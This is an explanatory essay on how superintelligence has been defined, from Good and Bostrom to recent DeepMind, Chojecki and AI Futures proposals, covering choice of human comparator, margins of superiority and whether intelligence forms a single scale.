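# The concept of superintelligence and what it would mean to exceed human cognition across all domains

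## The definitions of superintelligence and the dispute over them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually pictured as a computer system, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A domain is a class of related cognitive tasks, such as chess, mathematical proof or persuasion. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom offered it as tentative, but people who hope to build a superintelligence and people who hope to forbid one both rely on it. No existing system meets the definition. Many of the largest AI organisations nonetheless treat AI of human-level generality as a concrete target for the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues on what might come afterwards.

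### From ultraintelligence to superintelligence

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine, Good wrote, is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that such a machine would surpass people at designing machines, since that is itself an intellectual activity. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

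Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, because only skill at machine design matters to the argument. A machine that designed machines brilliantly but wrote bad novels would start the explosion just as well. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) shows how strict Good's wording is. If I(x, d) is the intelligence of x in domain d, a machine M qualifies only if I(M, d) is far greater than I(h, d) for every intellectual domain d and every human h, so one person whom M does not far surpass in one domain is enough to disqualify it.

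Bostrom's definitions are looser. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires superiority in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) omits the list of fields. The 2014 book of the same name contains two definitions, thirty pages apart, that do not quite match.

| Definition | How much better | Than whom | At what |
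|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | "the best human brains" | "every significant cognitive domain" |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 2 | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
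| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 3 | "greatly outperform" | "the best current human minds" | "many very general cognitive domains" |

Neither Bostrom's 1998 definition nor his 2014 one requires consciousness or a particular kind of hardware (the 1998 paper allows for cultured brain tissue). They differ on wisdom. The 1998 definition included general wisdom among the fields that a superintelligence had to master. In 2014 Bostrom describes an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet misjudges a few decisive questions, neglects precautions against catastrophe and collapses. He still counts it as a superintelligence if its problem-solving is strong enough, though under the 1998 wording it would have been a doubtful case at best.

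Bostrom also changed how he classified groups of people. The 1998 paper rules out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 Bostrom was treating firms, academic communities and even humankind as cognitive systems, any of which might become superintelligent with enough enhancement. Existing groups still don't qualify, but now because they are part of the standard that a superintelligence has to beat.

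Later writers mix the versions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) credits Bostrom with a definition that keeps the three fields from 1998 but uses humanity as the standard of comparison, then gives another that uses the best human brains. The difference matters because a system can be far better than most people at law and still be worse than the best lawyers.

### Intelligence, narrow and general

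None of these definitions explains what intelligence is. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom mostly lists cognitive capacities that the word covers, including creativity and social intuition. An endnote in the 2014 book points to a more exact definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is whatever situation it has to deal with.

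Legg and Hutter reached this definition by looking for what other definitions had in common, and they collected more than 70, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they argue that a definition must include goals, because the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. It must also include many environments, because skill in one fixed and familiar setting may be only a routine, while people usually take intelligence to mean the capacity to cope with situations that nobody could fully anticipate.

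Not everyone accepts this. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while knowledge and resources are insufficient. *On the universal definition of intelligence* discusses his view alongside Legg and Hutter's. A machine with a vast table of ready-made answers might achieve many goals, and so score well by Legg and Hutter's definition, while showing very little intelligence by Wang's. Bostrom's 2014 definition is based on "cognitive performance", so, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on results and not on how they are achieved.

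*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. He more or less concedes this. In his 2014 book, he expresses the growth of a system's intelligence as the design effort going into the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, but he calls the formula qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. The objection seriously weakens claims about how *fast* intelligence might grow. It does less to weaken the idea of superintelligence itself, since one can establish that a system beats every human at chess, proof and persuasion without having a unit of intelligence.

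The definition specifies "many domains" because, as Wilks (2019) points out, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. Without that phrase, it would include the pocket calculator. Systems whose ability is limited to one domain or a few are usually called narrow AI. Bostrom's example is the chess program Deep Fritz. He accepts phrases such as "engineering superintelligence" for a system that vastly outperforms the best human engineers, provided that the restriction is explicit. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) instead calls such systems "savants" and illustrates the contrast with a diagram of 20 imaginary domains, in which the savant exceeds human performance in two and the superintelligence in all but three. The diagram does not classify systems between these two cases, such as one that exceeds human performance in ten domains.

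Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between narrow AI and superintelligence, and refers to an AI system about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes the interchangeable use of AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence, but then defines AGI as an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. No living person can do every task that some human can, so a system that met this definition would already surpass every individual in breadth.

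*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. On this view, humans have only some of the abilities a fully general system would have, and such a system could do whatever a superintelligence could. The conclusion follows if "general" means general without limit, but not if AGI is measured against a typical human, because matching most people is different from greatly exceeding them. Even then, the transition from AGI to superintelligence may be hard to spot. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are.

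### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom admits that the chapter 3 definition is "still quite vague" and that systems with quite different strengths could satisfy it. To make it more definite, he describes three forms a superintelligence might take.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the original brain's speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

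A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, 700,000 of them would be alive there. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, one reader objected that scientific output does not grow in proportion to the number of scientists, because a research community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries. Both explanations suggest that MegaEarth's scientific output would probably be much less than a million times today's.

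A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom suggests that our species might have remained one more kind of ape without the mental machinery for complex language. A mind that gained an equally valuable faculty that no human has would be superintelligent in this sense.

The contrast between speed and quality is the older part of the scheme. In an August 1998 post titled *FAQ*, Bostrom called superintelligence based on speed "weak" and superintelligence based on quality "strong", and remarked that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. He also warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut. However, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) notes that a machine on restricted hardware might be qualitatively superintelligent even if it thought at human speed.

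Some forms fit the general definition better than others. An emulation of an ordinary person that runs ten thousand times faster than the original would far outperform humans on any task with a deadline. On tasks where extra time helps little, it might never match the best humans, and Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce the equivalent of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The definition does not specify how much speed counts towards performance, so it leaves open whether such an emulation "greatly exceeds" humans in virtually all domains.

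The best-known comparison in the subject concerns quality superintelligence, which Bostrom describes as intelligence at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. In the popular version, here called the chimpanzee comparison, a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. The comparison is often used to make a point about power. The survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* suggests that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably regret it. The comparison assumes that the gap between apes and people is mainly one of intelligence and that a gap of the same kind could open above us, and both assumptions need evidence.

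### Three senses in which the concept could be coherent

Critics who call superintelligence incoherent can mean quite different things, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

People who call superintelligence impossible may mean that its definition contradicts itself, as "the largest whole number" does. Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass humans at all intellectual activities, comes close to this if taken literally. Any careful adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so if that game counts as an intellectual activity, no machine can meet the definition. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem by requiring superiority in only "virtually all" domains. One program already beats every human at chess, and another predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. A single system could, without contradiction, have a great many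 such abilities. Whether anyone could build one is a separate question of engineering and physics.

Or they may mean that the definition settles too few cases. But a vague definition can still settle enough of them. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet people use the word "bald" without trouble because most heads are clear cases. Superintelligence has clear cases too. Deep Fritz is not superintelligent, and a system that beat the best experts by a wide margin at everything anyone thought to test would be. Bostrom accepts this vagueness. He requires a speed superintelligence to be "much" faster than a human, explains "much" as several orders of magnitude, and leaves the rest to the reader's good sense. Genewein and colleagues also see no need for a sharp threshold, because they treat intelligence as a continuum.

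But baldness varies mostly in how much hair someone has, while superintelligence varies in how many domains the system leads in, which people it outperforms and by how much. A system might be far ahead of the best humans in half of all domains and slightly behind typical humans in the rest, and the definition gives no way to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. There could then be many unclear cases, and real systems may well be among them.

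Finally, critics may mean that the concept cannot guide anyone who wants to build a superintelligence or prohibit one. Even a consistent and precise concept can fail to do this. For example, "the ticket that will win next week's lottery" identifies exactly one ticket but doesn't help anyone choose which to buy. Bostrom's definition has a similar weakness because it describes what a system can do and deliberately leaves out how the system works. Engineers can work around this to some extent, since they can keep improving performance across many domains without knowing where the threshold lies.

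Lawmakers have less room to leave the definition vague. Laws replace the vague concept of adulthood with an age, often eighteen, which works because anyone can check a date of birth and age roughly tracks maturity. A ban on building superintelligence would need a comparable substitute that inspectors could check before the system was finished.

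## Which humans, which tasks and what margin

Any substitute for Bostrom's 2014 definition would have to settle three things it leaves open. "Humans" could mean a typical person or an entire research field. The definition also doesn't specify which domains count as "virtually all domains of interest" or how large a margin "greatly" requires. Later writers have settled these questions so differently that the same system can count as a superintelligence under one proposal and fall well short under another.

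### The choice of comparator

The comparator is the person or group that a system has to beat. The least demanding one in use is the median person, which Genewein and colleagues adopt for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a somewhat higher standard for AGI, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". For superintelligence, Bostrom chose the best human brains in 1998, Chojecki chose ensembles of human experts in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), and Genewein and colleagues chose groups as large as a big corporation.

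A hypothetical system takes an exam with 100 hard problems in each of many fields and solves 80 in every field. The human scores below are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Comparator | Problems solved per field | A system that solves 80 is |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | 5 | far ahead |
| Well-educated adult | 15 | far ahead |
| Best individual in each field | 75 | slightly ahead |
| Ensemble of experts | 85 | slightly behind |
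| Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | 98 | well behind |

Every row describes the same system. It easily counts as AGI, and it might count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 standard if a lead of five problems makes it "much smarter". It falls short when compared with either kind of group.

"The best human brains" can also mean two things. It could mean the best chess player at chess, the best chemist at chemistry and so on, a composite standard that no living person meets. Or it could mean one gifted all-rounder, who would be much easier to beat, since even a polymath is an amateur in most fields. Bostrom's phrase "in practically every field" suggests the composite.

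### Google DeepMind's standard and the date of its tools

Genewein and colleagues set the most explicit and most demanding standard. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Each group works on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and "cultural artifacts" (such as textbooks) available in 2010. The system must also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it should take at most a year to do a decade of the group's work. Google DeepMind (2026), presenting the report on its website, shortens this to a system more capable than "large organisations of humans".

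Genewein and colleagues set the bar this high partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives, because a single AI system may run as millions of instances at once. They also use "collective" in an unusual sense, to mean the best that a large group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. In chess, for example, a committee of 10,000 would play badly, so the group would be judged by its best player.

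How much such a group outperforms its best member depends on the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, contrasts two examples. A company the size of Microsoft that took up the board game Go in 2010 could have found its strongest player but probably would not have played much better than that person. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. DeepMind's comparator is therefore much harder to beat at aircraft design than the best individual is, but it would be only slightly harder to beat at Go if people had to play unaided.

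The definition includes a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so without one the human standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no system could ever exceed them. Genewein and colleagues judge that the human group in their definition could not build a superintelligence in ten years starting from 2010.

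That rules out the extreme case but not milder ones. DeepMind started in 2010, and its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Tens of thousands of experts given ten years to win at Go would presumably write a similar program. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo as a superintelligence because it masters only one domain, but on their own terms, a program like it could be part of what a superintelligence is compared against. In any domain where the experts could build such narrow software, a superintelligence would have to beat the software as well as the experts.

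Nobody can assemble such a group for every task, so a verdict has to rely on estimates. The best evidence probably comes from problems on which a real field has already spent a decade or more. AI has begun to solve such problems in mathematics. One example from Genewein and colleagues is a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The definition requires comparable success in virtually all domains.

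Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which has no date in it. Under this definition, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They rejected it partly because it may set the bar much higher, since people might keep adding something useful to very capable systems. It also wrongly suggests that people would have no role left, when a system would still need them in order to produce things that people find worthwhile.

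### People with their tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to separating people from their tools. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that people today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They credit this power to knowledge and technology, and write that modern humans are in a sense already "'superintelligent' beings compared to pre-technological humans". Because AI is now part of that technology, they conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

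They make an exception for domains such as chess, where slowness handicaps humans so much that a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few other real-world cognitive tasks to be like this, because most do not depend on fast reactions or long sequences of rapid calculation.

Part of their conclusion follows simply from comparing AI with people who have AI. Those people can give the AI the task and accept its answer, so a sensible team need never do much worse than the AI alone, however capable it becomes. Even a machine that had cured every disease would not be more capable than "people with that machine". The comparison therefore can't show how far AI might surpass unaided humans. The human obsolescence definition is more informative because it measures how much the people add. Chess programs already meet that definition in their one domain, and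 the disagreement is over how many other domains will follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor choose a narrower comparison group when they turn their view into a testable prediction. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if those humans work in teams and have "simple automated tools". This is fairly close to DeepMind's approach, which allows people some tools but not the system under test.

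Counting the AI among people's tools also assumes that they control it. If it belongs to a rival, or does not do what they ask, it should be compared with people who don't have its help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of advanced AI, but that claim is separate from the one about relative intelligence.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Bostrom's "domains of interest" does not specify whose interest counts. Genewein and colleagues refer to domains of human interest and activity, which could include almost anything. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, uses jobs as a stand-in for domains. It requires a superintelligence to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, at a level far above the best humans, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. This puts a number on "virtually all",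 but it leaves out unpaid thinking and most work that must be done in person. It also does not specify which jobs make up the other 5%, though falling short in scientific research would matter more than falling short in data entry.

A stricter definition that covers every domain must allow for tasks that people already do perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, does this by grading performance within a domain. A *subhuman* system does worse than most people. A *par-human* system does about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A *weakly superhuman* system beats every human most of the time and most humans all of the time. A *strongly superhuman* system is better than all humans by a significant margin. Performance is *optimal* if it could not be improved.

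Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain, and a system can be optimal without beating anyone. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is therefore a problem for Good's definition but not for Yudkowsky's. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions for any reason, so a system that often lost at noughts and crosses could still meet his definition, but not Yudkowsky's.

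It is hard to say what counts as a significant margin on tasks that people already do almost perfectly. Suppose the best typists transcribe clear speech with 99% of the words correct, and a system gets 99.9%. The system isn't optimal, and a lead of 0.9 percentage points hardly looks significant. But it makes a tenth as many mistakes, which would matter a great deal to a court that relied on the transcripts. Whether the system is strongly superhuman depends on whether one measures correct words or errors.

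The ceiling on performance also depends on what the task includes. Within the rules of noughts and crosses, nothing is better than perfect play, but a system trying to win a physical game by any means could also distract its opponent or tamper with the board, and might be strongly superhuman at that. For most practical tasks, nobody knows where the ceiling is, since it depends on physical and logical limits as well as on the rules. Even in chess, no one has worked out perfect play, so no one can tell how close the best programs have come to it.

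### How much is "greatly"?

Chojecki proposes an exact test. His scale of autonomous AI runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-5, superintelligence. Evaluators sort tasks into families, which are roughly domains, and score the AI and an ensemble of experts on every task. The scores run from 0 to 1 but are easier to follow as points out of 100. For each family, the AI's margin is its average advantage divided by the standard error of that advantage:

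margin = average advantage ÷ (standard deviation of the advantages ÷ √number of tasks)

The standard deviation measures how much the AI's advantage varies from task to task. The standard error, the part in brackets, measures how far off the average would typically be because of which tasks the evaluators happened to pick. Chojecki suggests a pass mark of 2, because chance alone would rarely produce a margin that large.

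If the standard deviation is 10 points and a family contains 400 tasks, the standard error is 10 ÷ √400, or half a point. An AI that averages 71 when the experts average 70 then has a margin of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, which is enough for the "superhuman margin" that AAI-5 requires in that family.

With the same standard deviation, the lead needed to pass is 20 points divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

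| Tasks in the family | Lead needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 5 (the smallest family allowed) | 8.9 points |
| 25 | 4 points |
| 100 | 2 points |
| 400 | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points |

A system that leads by eight points fails the test if there are only five tasks, while one that leads by a quarter of a point passes if there are 10,000. The test detects a lead but does not show that it is large. AAI-5's other conditions concern self-improvement, coordination, accurate probabilities, cost and the adoption of new tools, and none sets a minimum lead over experts in a family.

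A simple fix is to choose a minimum lead in advance and test whether the system exceeds it. If the minimum were 20 points, a system would need an average lead of 21 points on the same 400 tasks to pass. Someone would still have to choose the minimum on grounds other than statistics.

AAI-5 also requires a system to reach the pass mark in every family, so no system could qualify if the experts already had perfect scores in even one. Chojecki allows evaluators to use the best existing software in place of human experts. Two equally capable systems released a month apart could then get different verdicts, because the later one would have to beat the earlier one.

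The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. To measure these gaps, the forecasters convert the share of people the AI would outperform into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. Since the AI would outperform everyone alive, they imagine drawing unlimited further people from the same population, as if from parallel Earths. They define the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if all of them had trained for the job. This keeps the bar from depending on how large or skilled each profession is.

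If the best human is s standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence has to be at 3s. A one-in-a-million performer is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so the superintelligence would have to be above 14. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would reach that level. Nobody could check that figure by observation, because it comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. A margin in standard deviations also measures how rare a performance would be among humans, not how much better it is. On a task where trained people all do about equally well, someone 14 standard deviations above the median might be only slightly more useful than the rest.

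### A corporation, a million copies and an expert in everything

Some people think large organisations, such as corporations, are already superintelligent. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many organisations have "supra-human intelligence" and work to increase it, for example by hiring analysts and using analytic software. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* accepts this only in a limited sense, because corporations fall short of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

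Whether a corporation counts as superintelligent depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Many large corporations would qualify if the comparison were with the median person, since they can give almost any task to an employee who is good at it. That makes the median person too low a standard for superintelligence. Against the best individuals, Arbital finds that corporations are strongly superhuman only at tasks that many people can split up and do at once. Strategy doesn't divide well, and corporations are "usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee". The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, beat a public team called "the World". A corporation also can't react faster than its members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could, but the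 company adds no thinking of its own at that moment.

Arbital also uses a criterion that doesn't require measuring how far an agent is ahead of humans. An agent is *efficient* relative to humans if people cannot reliably find a better estimate or plan than the one it already has. Corporations don't meet this criterion, because outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is pursuing. A superintelligence should meet it in every domain.

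Suppose a million software copies of a capable but unexceptional engineer run at normal human speed. If DeepMind's group consists of 50,000 experts, it puts in 500,000 person-years over its decade. The copies would put in as many in six months, within the year that DeepMind's standard allows. They might well outperform the experts on work that splits into independent pieces, such as checking a vast body of software for known kinds of mistakes.

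Copies help less with work that has to happen in sequence. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which one person running at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Copies also lack the variety of knowledge and approaches that makes human groups productive. They could develop some by spending a few years studying different fields, but they would all still have the same talents. A million copies of an unexceptional engineer fall short of superintelligence because progress in many domains depends more on a better idea than on additional labour, and the copies may never have that idea. Their number does not disqualify them, since Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

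*A system at expert level in every field at once* matches the best specialists without surpassing them in any field. The AI Futures Project treats it as a separate milestone on the way to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call it "arguably" a form of superintelligence but place it between AGI and superintelligence as they define it. It also fails Bostrom's 1998 test if each field is judged separately, because it isn't "much smarter" than the best human brains in any of them.

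But many problems belong to several fields. Developing a drug, for example, can require chemistry, statistics and patent law. With 200 fields there are more than 1.3 million combinations of three, and for most of them probably no living person is expert in all three. If each combination counts as a domain, the system would be ahead of every individual in nearly all domains, even if it were no better than the best specialist in any single field. The result changes again if the system is compared with a group, since a company can put a chemist, a statistician and a patent lawyer in the same room. The system's remaining advantages would be its speed and its access to any relevant knowledge that the specialists fail to explain to one another.

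## Intelligence as a single scale

Comparing a system with people field by field produces a long list of results. Much writing about AI assumes that one number can replace that list. On this view, animals, people and machines sit on a line from less to more intelligent, and AI moves along it from narrow AI to human level and then to superintelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and reject it. If they are right, the concept of superintelligence might seem to fail too, because there would be no single scale for a system to be at the top of.

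### The linear model and its critics

The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would "become less narrow" until it had the flexibility of human thought. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a machine that roughly matches a human baseline, then equals the combined intellect of humanity, then far exceeds it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* gives a more recent example from the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared the language model GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler". The essay objects that school levels measure distance only if everything between preschool and high school lies along one dimension, and that they may instead be stages that children happen to pass through in order.

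Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin with "human level", the most important point on the scale. They say it shifts, because people treated chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, then decided that it proved little. They also call it "arguably unprincipled", because apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and because a standard based on people gives little weight to what people do badly, such as holding many things in mind at once.

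Neither complaint weakens the definition of superintelligence much. Genewein and colleagues fix the comparator and its date, which stops the standard from shifting. A human standard also needs no deeper justification for a practical question. A lorry driver has good reason to ask whether the load will fit under a bridge, even though the bridge's height is not a natural unit of length.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of vagueness is harder to answer. To give a system one score for general intelligence, someone would have to sort cognitive tasks into types, weight each type, measure the system on all of them and combine the results. They argue that any such score would be "arbitrary and artificially precise", because for any model that puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, another that is about as plausible would give a very different answer.

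In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far surpasses people in some ways and has serious deficits in others. For example, a chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also makes up facts in a way that normal adults do not. Schneider's savants are much broader than a chess program, since they can combine material from many subjects.

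Schneider contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", an AI whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal human's. She doubts that AI will pass through this stage, because designers would have to weaken its superhuman skills to match ours. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent without ever being humanlike, and anyone waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning would miss the transition.

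A defender of the linear model could accept all this and still argue that an AI could pass human level *overall*, with its strengths balancing its weaknesses, just as hikers who take different routes up a mountain all pass the three-quarters mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments, with no neutral way to weigh them against one another.

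They call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". Because AI works so differently from a brain, they expect people to keep an advantage at some tasks, and they consider Schneider's "hyperintelligence" much likelier than superintelligence. Schneider's term covers both savant systems and superintelligences, so they presumably mean savant systems. This forecast about how AI will develop leaves open whether the concept of superintelligence is coherent.

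### The g factor and other candidates for the scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a measurable general intelligence underlying many kinds of performance would partly answer their objection. The best candidate is *g*, from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones, and he proposed that a single underlying ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers estimate *g* by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. In humans it typically captures 40–60% of this variation, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and it predicts educational attainment and job performance.

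Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which is well established, from g as a single capacity that causes the scores, which is disputed. The same correlations can arise without such a capacity. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. If there are 100 abilities that vary independently, and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. Across ten such tests, g would account for 55% of the variation, well within the range found in human test scores, even though nobody in this example has a general ability.

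Even if g has a single cause in people, it measures how members of a group differ. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls it "populational", meaning that it is a feature of the sample and does not show how general any one mind is. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to g, however important it was. For the same reason, a pattern found among people need not hold for another species or a machine. For example, fit people tend to run and swim faster than unfit people, but dolphins swim well and cannot run.

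Biologists have looked for g within other species, with mixed results. *A Modular Mind?* cites studies of mice in which one factor accounted for 23–44% of the variation. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes song sparrows as an exception, because their scores gave two factors and some tasks did not fit the main one. Where a general factor appears, its cause may differ from the cause in humans. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that other animals may rely more on learned associations in these tests, while people are more likely to work out rules.

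AI models show the pattern more strongly than people do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 language models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. Some of this reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Krakauer found that the general factor explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, but 77% after removing the trend by release date.

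Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the remaining correlation between test scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models were relatively strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to match Anthropic's priorities.

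Neither explanation provides a scale for comparing people to machines. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that g works for people because human brains are roughly alike, and that its counterpart works for language models because they are roughly alike too. If models took IQ tests and people took the models' tests, both scores would be much less informative. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans, so neither score can be trusted to measure it.

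OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure does not depend on correlations between tests, and OpenAI suggests it could become "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, and the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

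OpenAI concedes that perplexity misses the large gains models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. It also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Perplexity may be a good way to track one part of AI development, but OpenAI gives no human score for comparison, and a model's perplexity does not show which tasks it can do better than people.

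### Dominance and averages

One can ask whether a system surpasses people without adding up scores. Suppose human experts score 70 out of 100 on each of four tests, and two AI systems take the same tests.

| | Proof | Programming | Translation | Persuasion | Average, equal weights | Average, 0.7 on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 40 | 81.3 | 56.5 |
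| System B | 75 | 72 | 71 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |

With equal weights, A scores far above the experts. If persuasion has a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three tasks 0.1, A scores far below them. A falls behind whenever persuasion has more than 5/11 of the total weight, or about 0.45. These two weightings are small-scale versions of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y. A mathematician might defend the first and a diplomat the second, and the scores don't determine which is right.

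B beats the experts under every weighting, because its leads are 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 points, and any weighted average of those numbers lies between 0.5 and 5. B *dominates* the experts, meaning it does at least as well as they do on every task and better on some. Yet its unweighted average is about nine points lower than A's.

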